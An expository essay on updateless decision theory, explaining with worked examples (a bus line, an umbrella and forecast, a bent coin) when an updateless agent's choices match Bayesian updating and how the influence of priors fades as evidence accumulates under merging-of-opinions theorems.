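# Which choices of an updateless agent still depend on its prior after abundant evidence

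## Updateless agents, priors and what washout means

Updateless decision theory is an account of rational choice in which an agent picks the plan that looks best by its starting probabilities, then follows that plan whatever it observes. Its main rival is the standard Bayesian account, in which the agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in and chooses by the revised ones. The two accounts often recommend the same act. Where they disagree, the updateless agent's choices can still depend on its starting probabilities, even after far more evidence than two Bayesians with quite different starting points would need to act alike.

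### An example: bus or bicycle

Anna has moved to a new town and can take the bus or cycle to work. The bus line is either well run, with buses on time 90% of mornings, or badly run, with buses on time 40% of mornings. She thinks the two are equally likely. On Monday she works from home and watches the bus stop from her window. On Tuesday she has to travel to work. An on-time bus is worth 10 to her, a late bus 0, and cycling 6.

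A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before it has observed anything. Anna's prior assigns one half to each kind of bus line, if we ignore her earlier experience with buses. Her *history* on Tuesday morning is everything she has observed and done up to then, though only whether Monday's bus was late matters here. A *branch* is a possible course of events, distinguished from the others by what she observes in it, so here there are two. The prior probability of a branch is its *branch weight*, which is 0.65 if Monday's bus is punctual and 0.35 if it is late.

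A *policy*, or plan, assigns an act to every history the agent might face. With two histories and two acts, Anna has four plans. The *ex ante value* of a plan is the expected utility of the whole plan, computed with the prior.

| Plan for Tuesday | Contribution if Monday's bus is on time | Contribution if Monday's bus is late | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus in either case | 4.85 | 1.65 | 6.50 |
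| Cycle in either case | 3.90 | 2.10 | 6.00 |
| Bus after a punctual bus, cycle after a late one | 4.85 | 2.10 | 6.95 |
| Cycle after a punctual bus, bus after a late one | 3.90 | 1.65 | 5.55 |

Each contribution already includes the branch weight. For example, the 1.65 is 10 times 0.165, the prior probability of a late bus on Monday and a punctual one on Tuesday.

The last term is *posterior*, the prior conditioned on what the agent has observed. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, gives the usual definition, in which an agent that learns E changes its probability for any event A to P(A and E) divided by P(E), provided P(E) is above zero. If Monday's bus is late, Anna's probability that the line is well run drops from 1/2 to 0.05/0.35, or 1/7.

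### Choosing by the posterior and choosing by the plan

An *updating agent* conditions its prior on its history and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose Monday's bus was late. If Anna updates, she now puts the chance that Tuesday's bus will be on time at about 47 per cent. Taking the bus then has an expected utility of 4.7 and cycling has 6, so she cycles.

An *updateless agent* follows the policy with the highest ex ante value, whatever it has since observed. An updateless Anna could have drawn up the table on Sunday night. The third plan has the highest value and prescribes cycling after a late bus, so she cycles too, without needing the figure of 1/7.

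In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), AlephNeil illustrates the difference with a tree of possible moves. Updating greys out every path that does not pass through the agent's present state of information. An updateless agent greys out nothing and maximises expected utility over the whole tree. For an agent with a good memory, greying out paths does no harm if the tree contains only the agent's own moves and chance events. It can do harm if the tree also contains what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", mechanisms whose behaviour depends on what the agent would do in some situation, whether or not the agent has yet acted in it. Anna's bus company has no such mechanism. What she would do after a late bus does not affect what happens to her after a punctual one, so her two ways of choosing agree.

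### Wei Dai's proposal and its correction

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. According to the forum's encyclopedia entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory addresses the problem of dynamic inconsistency. The entry calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, it would commit in advance to one choice but make a different one when the moment came. For example, getting up early may seem worthwhile the evening before but much less so when the alarm rings. Impatience causes that reversal, but learning can cause one too. Someone who has found out how a gamble ended may no longer want to honour terms they would gladly have accepted beforehand.

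In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) treats decision theory as a design problem and asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. It has a list of programs, each a candidate for what the world is. For every possible Y, it estimates how those programs would run if it returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never replaces its prior with a posterior. The algorithm can ignore a candidate world if that world never supplies the input X and nothing in it depends on the algorithm's output for X. Dai remarks that the algorithm need not set that world's probability to zero and rescale the rest. But a world that the input has ruled out stays in the calculation if the output for X still affects what happens there.

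This first version optimised the output for one input at a time, so it could fail to coordinate with itself. Dai repaired this fault in February 2010. *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates it with an experimenter who tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent has seen heads, and treats its answer to tails as a separate fact about which it is unsure. If it gives probability q to having answered "$20" on tails, then asking for $20 is worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q). Whenever q is below one third it asks for $10, and it may do the same on tails. An agent that compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs cannot make this mistake, because "$20 on both" yields $20, "$10 on both"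 yields $10, and the two mixed mappings yield nothing.

In the 2009 version, an agent's choice could depend on its prior beliefs about its own behaviour. The correction, which has the agent select the whole mapping at once, removes that dependence, so any remaining dependence on the prior must come from the agent's probabilities about the world.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short technical note, writes out the corrected rule. Let f be a policy, E a complete course of events, M(f, E) the probability that E happens if the agent follows f, and U(E) the utility of E. Then

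EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible E. The agent finds the policy f* for which this sum is largest and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). As McAllister points out, the search for f* does not depend on any input. An agent that remembers f* never has to calculate an expected utility again. The last column of Anna's table is this sum for each of her four plans.

Where the prior enters the formula is partly a choice of notation. In Anna's case, the branch weights are part of M. In Dai's formalism, E lists what happens in all the candidate worlds at once, and U multiplies the value of what happens in each world by that world's weight. Dai notes that an ordinary probability distribution over worlds can supply these weights only if what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another. This assumption about the agent's values holds for many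 familiar preferences, but some agents will violate it. In either notation, the weights used to compare policies do not change when the agent observes something.

### What an updateless agent does with evidence

An updateless agent still acts on what it observes. In the formula, a policy is a function of X, which contains the whole history, and the best policy will usually prescribe different acts for different histories, as Anna's best plan does. The name "updateless" can wrongly suggest that the agent ignores what it sees or would rather not know.

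Dai works through a case with many more histories. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them out one by one. Before each draw, the algorithm states a probability that the next ball will be red. It receives a logarithmic score, which rewards assigning high probability to what happens. The algorithm looks for the rule from histories to predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best rule is to state the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. In Dai's sample run, the predictions start at 1/2, fall to 4/9 after a red ball and to 3/8 after a second, then rise to 3/7 after a white one. A Bayesian would state the same probabilities, but the algorithm gives every order of drawing the same weight throughout, including orders that the draws have already ruled out.

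Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), wrote that he does not see updatelessness as a refusal to learn. He said that learning from the updateless standpoint means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that branch. Soto agreed, and conceded that his essay had perhaps unfairly caricatured updateless agents as scared of information. An updateless agent may well decide to let a future act depend on a future observation, if doing so looks best under its prior. In other cases it will decide against this, for instance because its prior implies that another party could exploit the dependence.

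In his reply, Soto also argues that no rule independent of belief settles which acts should depend on which observations, and that agents with different priors will settle it differently. An updateless agent's prior therefore determines how much weight each branch gets and, through those weights, how the agent will respond to evidence. So it is less obvious for two updateless agents than for two Bayesians that more evidence must eventually bring them into agreement.

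### Agreement in belief and agreement in action

The standard Bayesian answer to the complaint that priors are arbitrary is that the differences between them fade as evidence accumulates. This fading is called *washout*, and it can happen in beliefs or in behaviour.

The classical theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, concerns beliefs. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, state it for two probability measures that are updated on the same growing body of information. If every event to which the second gives probability zero also has probability zero under the first, then with probability 1 under the first, their predictions of future events become close. Without this condition, predictions can stay far apart. A neighbour of Anna's who gave probability zero to the line being badly run would still expect nine buses in ten to be punctual after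 a hundred late ones. Nielsen reports an objection to the words "with probability 1" from the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman, who say that such theorems describe what Bayesian agents are sure will happen to their opinions, which is weaker than showing that it does happen.

Behaviour can wash out before opinions do. Another neighbour, Ben, has Anna's tastes but starts out 90 per cent confident that the line is well run. Given their utilities, the bus is the better choice when the probability of a well-run line is above 0.4. After one late bus, Ben's probability is 0.6 and Anna's is about 0.14, so he takes the bus and she cycles. If they had watched for a second morning and seen another late bus, his would be 0.2 and hers about 0.03. Both would then cycle, even though their probabilities would still differ by a factor of about seven.

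Updating agents with the same utilities act alike once their posteriors agree, except in near-ties, because their priors affect their choices only through their posteriors. An updateless agent can also calculate a posterior, and will state it if its plan rewards accurate predictions, as in the urn example. But it does not rank its policies by that posterior, so two updateless agents' posteriors can converge without their actions converging. Suppose two updateless agents who began with different odds for tails both watch a coin land heads. They are now equally certain that it landed heads. If someone asks them to pay because a predictor would have rewarded agents who pay in this situation had the coin landed tails, they may still answer differently because of their different prior odds.

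An updateless agent's prior therefore can't wash out of its weights, because the weights never change. But a longer history can change whether the prior still affects the agent's act. Two updateless agents might have the same utilities and options, and priors P and Q that both allow for the same evidence. Each has its own best policy, f*<sub>P</sub> and f*<sub>Q</sub>, and both receive the same history X. The question is for which choices f*<sub>P</sub>(X) and f*<sub>Q</sub>(X) come to agree as X grows, whatever the two priors were, and for which they need never agree.

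## When the best advance plan matches Bayesian choice

A choice is *branch-local* if it affects payoffs only in the branch where the agent makes it and does not alter which branches occur. If all of an updateless agent's choices are branch-local, it plans to do in each branch what an updating agent with the same prior would do there. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, writes that the two methods give identical policies "in normal problems". He considers a problem a fair test of an updating agent only if the agent's payoff depends on how it behaves given the inputs it actually received. He offers no proof that the policies are identical, but a proof takes only a few lines and shows which assumptions the agreement needs.

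### An umbrella and a forecast

Anna is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her prior probability for rain is 0.3. Before she leaves, she will hear a forecast of rain or dry weather that is right 80 per cent of the time on both wet and dry days. Carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 1 whatever the weather, and getting soaked lowers it by 5. The branch with a forecast of rain has weight 0.38, with 0.24 from wet days and 0.14 from dry ones. The branch with a dry forecast has weight 0.62, of which 0.06 comes from wet days.

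| Plan | Contribution if the forecast is rain | Contribution if the forecast is dry | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in either case | −0.38 | −0.62 | −1.00 |
| No umbrella in either case | −1.20 | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| Umbrella only after a forecast of rain | −0.38 | −0.30 | −0.68 |
| Umbrella only after a dry forecast | −1.20 | −0.62 | −1.82 |

Each branch has two possible contributions, one with the umbrella and one without. The best plan takes the better figure from each column, −0.38 and −0.30, for a total of −0.68.

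If Anna updates instead, she waits for the forecast and computes her posterior. After a forecast of rain, her probability of rain is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so going without the umbrella has an expected utility of −3.16, compared with −1 for carrying it. After a dry forecast, her probability of rain is about 0.10, so going without has an expected utility of −0.48, and carrying it is still −1. She therefore carries the umbrella after a forecast of rain and otherwise leaves it at home, just as she would under the best plan. Her −3.16 and −1 are the table's −1.20 and −0.38 divided by the branch weight, 0.38, and dividing both by the same positive number does not change which is larger.

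### The proof

Let o be the agent's history at the moment of choice, w a possible world, and u(w, a) the utility of doing a in w. The branch weight is P(o), the posterior probability of w is P(w|o), and a policy π prescribes the act π(o). If choices are branch-local, the ex ante value of the policy is

U(π) = Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o) Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w|o) u(w, π(o)).

The inner sum, written V(o, π(o)), is the prescribed act's expected utility under the posterior. Anna's −3.16 is one such value, and the formula multiplies it by 0.38 to give the −1.20 in her table. Each term of the outer sum contains only one of the policy's prescriptions, so the agent can maximise the sum one term at a time.

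Suppose that π prescribes an act with the highest V in every branch. No rival policy does better in any term, so no rival has a higher total. Now suppose instead that π prescribes an inferior act in some branch c whose weight is above zero. Replace that act with the best one, b, and leave the rest of the policy alone. Only one term changes, and the total rises by

P(c) × [V(c, b) − V(c, π(c))],

which is positive, so π was not the best policy. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every branch with positive prior probability, it prescribes an act that an updating agent could choose. For histories with prior probability zero it may prescribe anything, and where two acts tie, several policies are optimal.

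The weight P(c) determines how much the improvement adds to the plan's value, but not whether it is an improvement. The best plan assigns the same act to a branch whether its prior probability is one in a million or one half, provided the posterior within the branch is the same.

### What the proof assumes

The agent ranks policies by expected utility, so a policy's value is a sum with one term for each branch. An agent that also disliked variable results would have to evaluate the policy as a whole, because how much its payoffs vary depends on all the branches together. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* (Okasha 2012), which applies the theorem to natural selection, describes a biological version of this problem. When animals share a risk, such as a harsh winter that strikes the whole population, selection penalises policies whose results vary a lot, even if they produce more offspring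 on average.

The probabilities of the observations, which serve as the branch weights, do not depend on the policy here, although McAllister's general formula allows the probability of a course of events to depend on the whole policy. If a plan to carry an umbrella after forecasts of rain made such forecasts rarer, the weights would differ from plan to plan and could no longer be ignored when comparing plans.

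In the formula, a policy affects the payoff in a branch only through the act it prescribes there. The utility term is u(w, π(o)), which depends on the act prescribed for the history that occurs, rather than u(w, π), which could depend on everything the policy prescribes. For example, how wet Anna gets after a forecast of rain does not depend on what she would have done after a dry forecast. The proof does not cover *linked choices*, which change the payoff or probability of another branch.

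One condition is that the agent can combine any act in one branch with any act in another. Anna's case would fail this condition if she had to leave a single instruction the night before with a flatmate, who packs her bag without hearing the forecast. This would leave only the first two plans in the table, and the better one is to carry the umbrella in either case. After a dry forecast she would then have an umbrella that she would have left at home if she had been free to choose after hearing it.

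Writing the posterior as P(w|o) also assumes that the agent learns some proposition with certainty, that the propositions it might learn form a partition (exactly one of them is true), and that it already had an opinion about each of them (Pettigrew 2019, *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*). Philosophers disagree about whether all learning is like this, but Pettigrew thinks they all accept that some of it is, such as reading a digital bathroom scale or counting the spots on a ladybird. Hearing a forecast also fits these assumptions.

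Pettigrew points out that the usual arguments for updating also assume that a rule permits only one response to each piece of evidence. For acts, this assumption doesn't change the best attainable value, because randomising between acts gives an average of their values, which can't exceed the highest. If Anna tossed a coin after a forecast of rain to decide whether to take the umbrella, that branch would contribute −0.79, halfway between the −0.38 and −1.20 that the two acts would contribute.

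The agent must also be able to follow the policy. "Carry the umbrella if and only if it will rain" would be worth −0.30, better than −0.68, but Anna cannot follow it because the forecast does not tell her for certain whether it will rain. In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) discusses the corresponding plan for belief, the "omniscience plan" of being certain of every truth, and asks what entitles us to exclude it. Defining a policy as a function of the agent's history excludes such plans from the start.

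That definition matters when someone can learn a proposition without becoming certain that they have learned it. In Zendejas Medina's example, you open your eyes and either see a hand or suffer a demon's illusion of one. On one view of evidence, you learn that you have a hand if you really see it, but only that you seem to see one if it is an illusion. Conditioning on "I seem to see a hand" leaves some probability that the hand is real, while conditioning on "that is all I learned" leaves none, because you would have learned more if the hand were real. The proof sums over what the agent has learned, so in a case like this the best policy matches an updating agent that conditions on having received its evidence, not merely on what the evidence states. According to Zendejas Medina, several philosophers have concluded from this that the planning arguments support a different rule from ordinary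 conditioning. He resists that conclusion by questioning which advance plans an agent must carry out. The two rules agree in Anna's case because she hears a forecast of rain exactly when the forecast is rain.

### Choices made in sequence

Most agents make more than one choice, and their early choices affect what they can do later. The result still holds if the agent has *perfect recall*, meaning that it never forgets what it has observed or done. Each history then contains the earlier histories that led to it, so the histories form a tree. An act can affect what the agent later observes and gains, provided it does so only in the part of the tree that follows that act. The weight of a later history is the prior probability of its observations given the acts it contains, and it doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes elsewhere in the tree.

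The proof uses backward induction, starting from the last choices and working back to the first. Each final choice is like Anna's choice about the umbrella, so an act that is best by the posterior is also best for the plan. We can then replace each final choice with the value of its best act, which makes the choices just before it final, and the same argument applies to them. Without perfect recall, the same remembered history might occur at two moments in one course of events, and a single prescription would then have effects at both.

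Suppose Anna must pay 0.1 to hear the forecast. If she doesn't pay, her best option is to carry the umbrella, for −1. If she pays, the best use of the forecast is worth −0.68 (from the table), which the fee lowers to −0.78, so she pays. There are 16 plans, since she has two options at the start and two in each of three later situations, but she needs only four comparisons to find the best. An updating Anna who correctly foresees her own later choices makes the same four comparisons.

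The economist Galanis describes two properties that form the basis of backward induction. Dynamic consistency ensures that a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal later. Under consequentialism, preferences at a later stage ignore forgone payoffs and events that did not occur. An updateless agent is dynamically consistent by design because it keeps judging plans by the prior, while an updating agent is consequentialist by design because it gives no weight to what its evidence has ruled out. If choices are branch-local, each kind of agent also acts as though it had the other property.

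Dynamic consistency alone does not justify Bayesian updating, because an updateless agent is dynamically consistent without updating. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for updating, but that justification also needs consequentialism, or some other reason to disregard branches that did not occur.

### The planning arguments for updating

Most of those who developed this mathematics wanted to justify updating, or at least to explain why learning is useful. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) considers someone who must choose between two acts after learning whether an event B has occurred. He restates the problem without reference to time, as a choice among four composite acts, each of which specifies what the person does if B occurs and what they do if it doesn't. Anna's four plans are composite acts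 of this kind. Savage then shows that a best composite act can contain an act for B only if the person would choose that act given B.

Savage argues for this before he introduces numerical probabilities. He relies on a postulate suggested by what he calls the sure-thing principle. He illustrates the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won, so he buys it without waiting for the result. According to the postulate, if two acts have the same consequences outside B, a person's preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. Expected utility satisfies the postulate because the shared terms cancel, just as the terms for the other branches cancelled in the proof when only π(c) changed.

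In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea to two manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and explains Good's reasoning by comparing two orders of calculation. Someone who decides without the information adds up the value of each act over all the possible observations and picks the act with the highest total. If they wait for the information instead, they pick the best act for each observation and then add up the results, which can't give a lower total. Anna's total is −1 without the forecast and −0.68 with it, so the forecast is worth 0.32 to her.

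Skyrms also points out that one of Good's unstated premises is that observing something does not interfere with it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is already spent when he needs it. Good's theorem needs the premise because it compares looking with not looking. The best plan matches updating even without the premise, because that result only compares ways of responding to an observation the agent will make anyway. Costello would have done better not to light the match, but his best plan for what to do after lighting it is still the one an updating agent would follow.

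Another unstated premise is that the agent is sure it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to insert a "mindworm" into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. The prisoner has good reason to avoid information, however easy it is to get. An updateless agent that is certain to follow its plan doesn't have this reason, because the plan already specifies what to do after each observation, whatever the agent later believes.

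Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, compared rules for revising beliefs. Suppose an agent knows that it will learn which member of a partition is true, revise its beliefs by some rule, and then choose the act with the highest expected utility under the revised beliefs. Judged by the agent's present beliefs, conditioning does at least as well as any other rule in every decision, and better in some. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization*, a post on the M-Phi blog, gives the proof step by step. After conditioning, the chosen act has at least as much expected utility under the posterior as any other act. The proof multiplies both sides of this inequality by the prior probability of the evidence, which reverses the division in Anna's example, and then sums over the partition.

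The same calculation can assess beliefs by their accuracy instead of by the decisions they lead to. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditioning is the only rule that maximises expected "epistemic utility", a measure of how good it is to hold certain beliefs given how the world is. The proof requires a measure on which any set of probabilities has a better expected score than every alternative, when those same probabilities are used to calculate the expectation. The Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), is one such measure. If Anna always states her prior probability for rain, 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.21. The best plan is to state 0.63 after a forecast of rain and 0.10 after a dry one, which lowers the expected penalty to about 0.14. An updateless agent scored this way will therefore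 state the posterior, as Dai's algorithm did with the urn.

Another argument for updating is based on bets. Suppose Anna plans to give rain a probability of only 0.5 after a forecast of rain, and will accept any bet she considers fair. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 0.63 that pays 1 if it rains, and promises a refund if the forecast is dry. This price is fair by her prior. If the forecast is rain, he buys the ticket back for 0.5, which she then considers fair, so she loses 0.13. He also offers a side bet, fair by her prior, that pays her 0.08 if the forecast is rain and costs her 0.05 if it is dry. Together, these bets lose her 0.05 whatever the forecast and the weather. If she had compared complete plans for dealing with the bookmaker, she would have seen that this one loses 0.05 and that refusing every bet loses nothing.

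Pettigrew shows that this betting argument is weaker when a rule may permit several responses to the same evidence. He imagines a meteorologist, Condi, waiting to hear whether a hurricane has struck Florida. Her prior is 60 per cent for Panama City and 20 per cent for Pensacola, with the rest divided between two towns in other states. If she learns that it struck Florida, conditioning gives 75 per cent for Panama City and 25 per cent for Pensacola. A looser rule might permit either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20, with similar options if it struck elsewhere. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her if she follows such a rule, provided her prior is a suitable average of the beliefs it permits. Brown's kind of argument can still exclude the rule if we value it at each world by averaging the results of the responses it permits there, which is how Anna's coin toss received its value of −0.79.

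Okasha makes the argument more general by dropping beliefs from it altogether. His example is an animal foraging where there may be a snake (probability 1/3), a leopard (1/6) or no predator (1/2). It can stay put, climb a tree or flee, and a signal tells it whether there is a predator but not which kind. The payoffs are numbers of offspring:

| Situation | Staying put | Climbing | Fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
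| No predator | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Snake | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Leopard | 0 | 0 | 2 |

There are nine policies. Always staying put yields 5 offspring on average. Staying when the signal is "safe" and fleeing when it is "unsafe", which protects the animal against the worst outcome, yields 5.67. The Bayesian policy is to stay when the signal is "safe" and climb when it is "unsafe", because a snake is twice as likely as a leopard, and it yields 6.33. Okasha then proves in general that a policy has the highest expected payoff if and only if it responds to each signal with an act that is best given that signal.

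Okasha's theorem is stronger than Brown's. Brown assumed that the agent will choose by its revised beliefs, and asked only how it should revise them. As Okasha points out, that leaves open whether a different way of revising beliefs, combined with a different way of choosing, might do better. His theorem covers every policy, meaning every function from signals to acts, however the organism arrives at it. An updateless agent need not revise any beliefs to choose, so only a theorem about policies applies to it directly.

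### Agreement in acts

We can't tell from Anna's behaviour with the umbrella whether she has updated. She would behave the same if she had settled on the best plan the night before, or if she wrongly thought the forecast infallible and gave rain a probability of 1 or 0 after hearing it. She might also just follow the rule "umbrella when they say rain" without ever having thought about probabilities. Okasha insists on the same distinction between acting like a Bayesian and updating when he discusses animals. Many simple animals respond to signals as a Bayesian would, but presumably have no internal representation of the world to update.

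If Anna is updateless, she still gives the dry-forecast branch a weight of 0.62 after she hears a forecast of rain. But that branch adds the same amount to her expected utility whatever she plans to do if rain is forecast, so she chooses the same act as she would if she left the branch out.

Zendejas Medina explains that the planning arguments first show that the best plan is to condition on the evidence, and then assume that a rational agent carries out the plan it earlier judged best. The arguments need this assumption to conclude that anyone should update, but it is controversial. Pettigrew notes that some philosophers deny that people must plan their responses to evidence at all, and that he has himself denied that they must always stick to such plans. An updateless agent follows the best plan by definition, so the assumption is not in dispute for it. Where the arguments' other premises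 hold, it will therefore act as a Bayesian would, but this doesn't show that its probabilities have changed.

The theorem also compares agents that share a prior. Suppose Ben has Anna's utilities, but his prior probability of rain is only 0.05. After a forecast of rain, his posterior is about 0.17 and going without the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.87, so he leaves it at home. He does this whether he updates or follows the plan that is best under his own prior. Anna carries hers under either method, so one forecast is not enough evidence to make them act alike.

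## Why the prior then fades from behaviour

After one forecast of rain, Anna takes an umbrella and Ben doesn't, because they started with different probabilities for rain. A prior enters a branch-local choice through the branch weight P(o) and through the posterior P(w|o), which determines the expected utility of each act. The branch weight drops out of the choice immediately, but the posterior loses its dependence on the prior only as evidence accumulates.

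Anna gives the branch in which the forecast is rain a weight of 0.38 and Ben gives it 0.23, but this difference doesn't contribute to their disagreement, because a branch's weight multiplies the value of every act in it equally. Even after a single observation, two agents with the same posterior and the same utilities will make the same branch-local choice, however much they disagree about how likely their present situation was to arise.

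### How evidence outweighs prior odds

The gradual part is easiest to follow in odds. For two hypotheses H and K,

P(H|o) / P(K|o) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(o|H) / P(o|K)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. A forecast of rain has probability 0.8 on a wet day and 0.2 on a dry one, so it multiplies the odds for rain by four. Anna's odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, and Ben's from 1:19 to 4:19. With these utilities, an umbrella is worth carrying once the odds pass 1:4, and Ben's are still just below that. If a second forecaster, equally reliable and with independent errors, also predicts rain, his odds become 16:19 and he takes an umbrella too. Ten such forecasts would turn odds of a million to one against rain into slightly better than even.

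Evidence is usually more mixed than that. Suppose Anna and Ben go back to watching the bus stop for ten mornings. Six buses are late and four are on time, which is typical of a badly run line. Each late bus multiplies the odds that the line is badly run by 6, and each on-time bus multiplies them by 4/9. Together the ten mornings multiply the odds by about 1,820. Anna's probability that the line is well run falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, and Ben's falls from 0.9 to 0.005.

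Ben's odds for a well-run line started at nine times Anna's and are still nine times hers, because each observation multiplies both people's odds by the same number. The gap between their probabilities shrinks because both are now close to zero, where a factor of nine makes little difference. In logarithms, the prior is a fixed starting amount, and each morning's evidence is added to it. On a badly run line, a morning adds about 0.75 on average to the natural log of the odds that the line is badly run. Ben's initial optimism is 2.2 on the same scale, so about three mornings of evidence offset it.

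The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a general result of this kind, the Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem. As evidence accumulates, the posterior probabilities of false hypotheses very probably approach 0.

The evidence must distinguish between the hypotheses. Suppose a badly run bus line might have either old buses or too few drivers, and both faults would make buses late equally often. Watching the stop then leaves Anna's odds between the two faults unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the preservation of such ratios the essence of conditioning. If Anna were deciding whether to apply for a job as a driver, her choice might keep depending on her prior, whether or not she updated, until she found evidence that distinguished the two faults.

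### The merging theorem

Anna and Ben agree on how each kind of bus line behaves and differ only over which kind they have. Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem holds with less agreement than this. Suppose two agents have priors P and Q over infinite sequences of observations, and let d<sub>n</sub> be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event after conditioning on the same first n observations. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then d<sub>n</sub> tends to 0 with probability 1 under Q. If the converse also holds, d<sub>n</sub> tends to 0 with probability 1 under P too.

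The two-way condition is that the agents "agree on what events are possible", as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition is essentially necessary for merging. It fails for a neighbour who rules out a badly run line from the start. The theorem, as Nielsen and Stewart state it in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, also assumes that the evidence eventually settles every event in question, but Anna's observations of the bus stop would never settle whether the trouble was old buses or too few drivers.

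*Merging of Opinions*, an online QuantEcon lecture, proves the theorem by tracking the ratio of the probabilities the two priors gave to everything observed so far. This is the ratio of the two agents' branch weights. For Ben and Anna, it starts at 1 and is 0.201 after the ten mornings. If the line is badly run, it approaches 0.2, which is Ben's prior probability for a badly run line divided by Anna's.

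Under the theorem's condition, the ratio settles at some finite number above zero, with probability 1 according to Q. A new observation changes the ratio only if the two agents gave that observation different probabilities, so once the ratio has almost stopped moving, their predictions must be close. Anna now gives tomorrow's bus a 0.400 chance of being on time, and Ben gives it 0.402.

But the ratio settles at 0.2, not at 1. Although their posteriors merge, Anna's weight for the branch they are in will stay about five times Ben's, however many more late buses they see. This disagreement has no effect on what they do as long as their choices are branch-local.

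The prior's influence need not fade steadily either. Nielsen and Stewart give an example, restated here as an election. Two people give a candidate probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of winning, and both regard a certain coin as fair and unrelated to the election. Each gives probability 0.5 to a "match", meaning that the candidate wins and the coin lands heads, or she loses and it lands tails. Both then see the coin land heads. A match now requires her to win, so their probabilities for it become 0.1 and 0.9. Before the toss, both would have paid 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a match, but only one would do so afterwards. They will agree again once they learn the election result.

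### When two agents choose alike

Anna and Ben can act alike even if their posteriors differ. With two options, both posteriors only need to be on the same side of the point where the best act changes, such as 0.2 for the umbrella or 0.4 for the bus.

Suppose Anna and Ben watch someone toss a bent coin and are unsure of its chance of heads. A *beta prior*, written Beta(a, b), conveniently represents this uncertainty. An agent with this prior initially gives heads a probability of a/(a + b). After k heads in n tosses, the probability is (a + k)/(a + b + n), as though the agent had already seen a heads and b tails before the first toss. Anna's prior is Beta(1, 1), which spreads her belief evenly over all possible chances of heads, so her initial estimate is 0.5. Ben's is Beta(8, 2), so his initial estimate is 0.8. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, Anna's estimate is 601/1,002, or 0.5998, and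 Ben's is 608/1,010, or 0.6020.

Someone now offers each of them a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. Both buy at a price of 0.55. At 0.601, only Ben buys, so their priors still affect this choice after a thousand tosses.

The closer the price is to the coin's observed frequency of heads, the more evidence Anna and Ben need before they agree. If 60 per cent of tosses land heads, they agree to buy at 0.55 after five tosses, to refuse at 0.61 after more than 190, and to refuse at 0.601 after more than 1,990. They never agree at exactly 0.60, because Ben's estimate approaches 0.60 from above and Anna's from below, but the gain or loss each expects keeps shrinking. After 1,000 tosses, Ben expects to gain 0.002 from buying the ticket and Anna expects to lose 0.0002.

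This holds for other choices too. Suppose the possible utilities span a range of at most R, and two agents' posteriors differ by at most d on every event. Their expected utilities for any given act then differ by at most dR. If one agent's best act beats every alternative by more than 2dR, the other agent will choose it too. If they do choose differently, each will think the other's choice loses at most 2dR in expected utility. As d tends to 0, so does this loss, and the agents can disagree only between nearly tied acts.

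How quickly d falls depends on which events matter to the choice. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with prior Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with prior Beta(8, 1), who watch a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. Over 600 tosses, the gap between their probabilities for heads on the next toss falls from 0.78 to 0.01. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event defined on the endless sequence of future tosses falls only from 0.99 to 0.23. They could still disagree substantially about a bet that the long-run share of heads will exceed some value near 0.64.

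The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not strictly apply to this simulation, because both priors give probability zero to a chance of exactly 0.65. QuantEcon instead uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both posteriors approach the same bell curve around the observed frequency.

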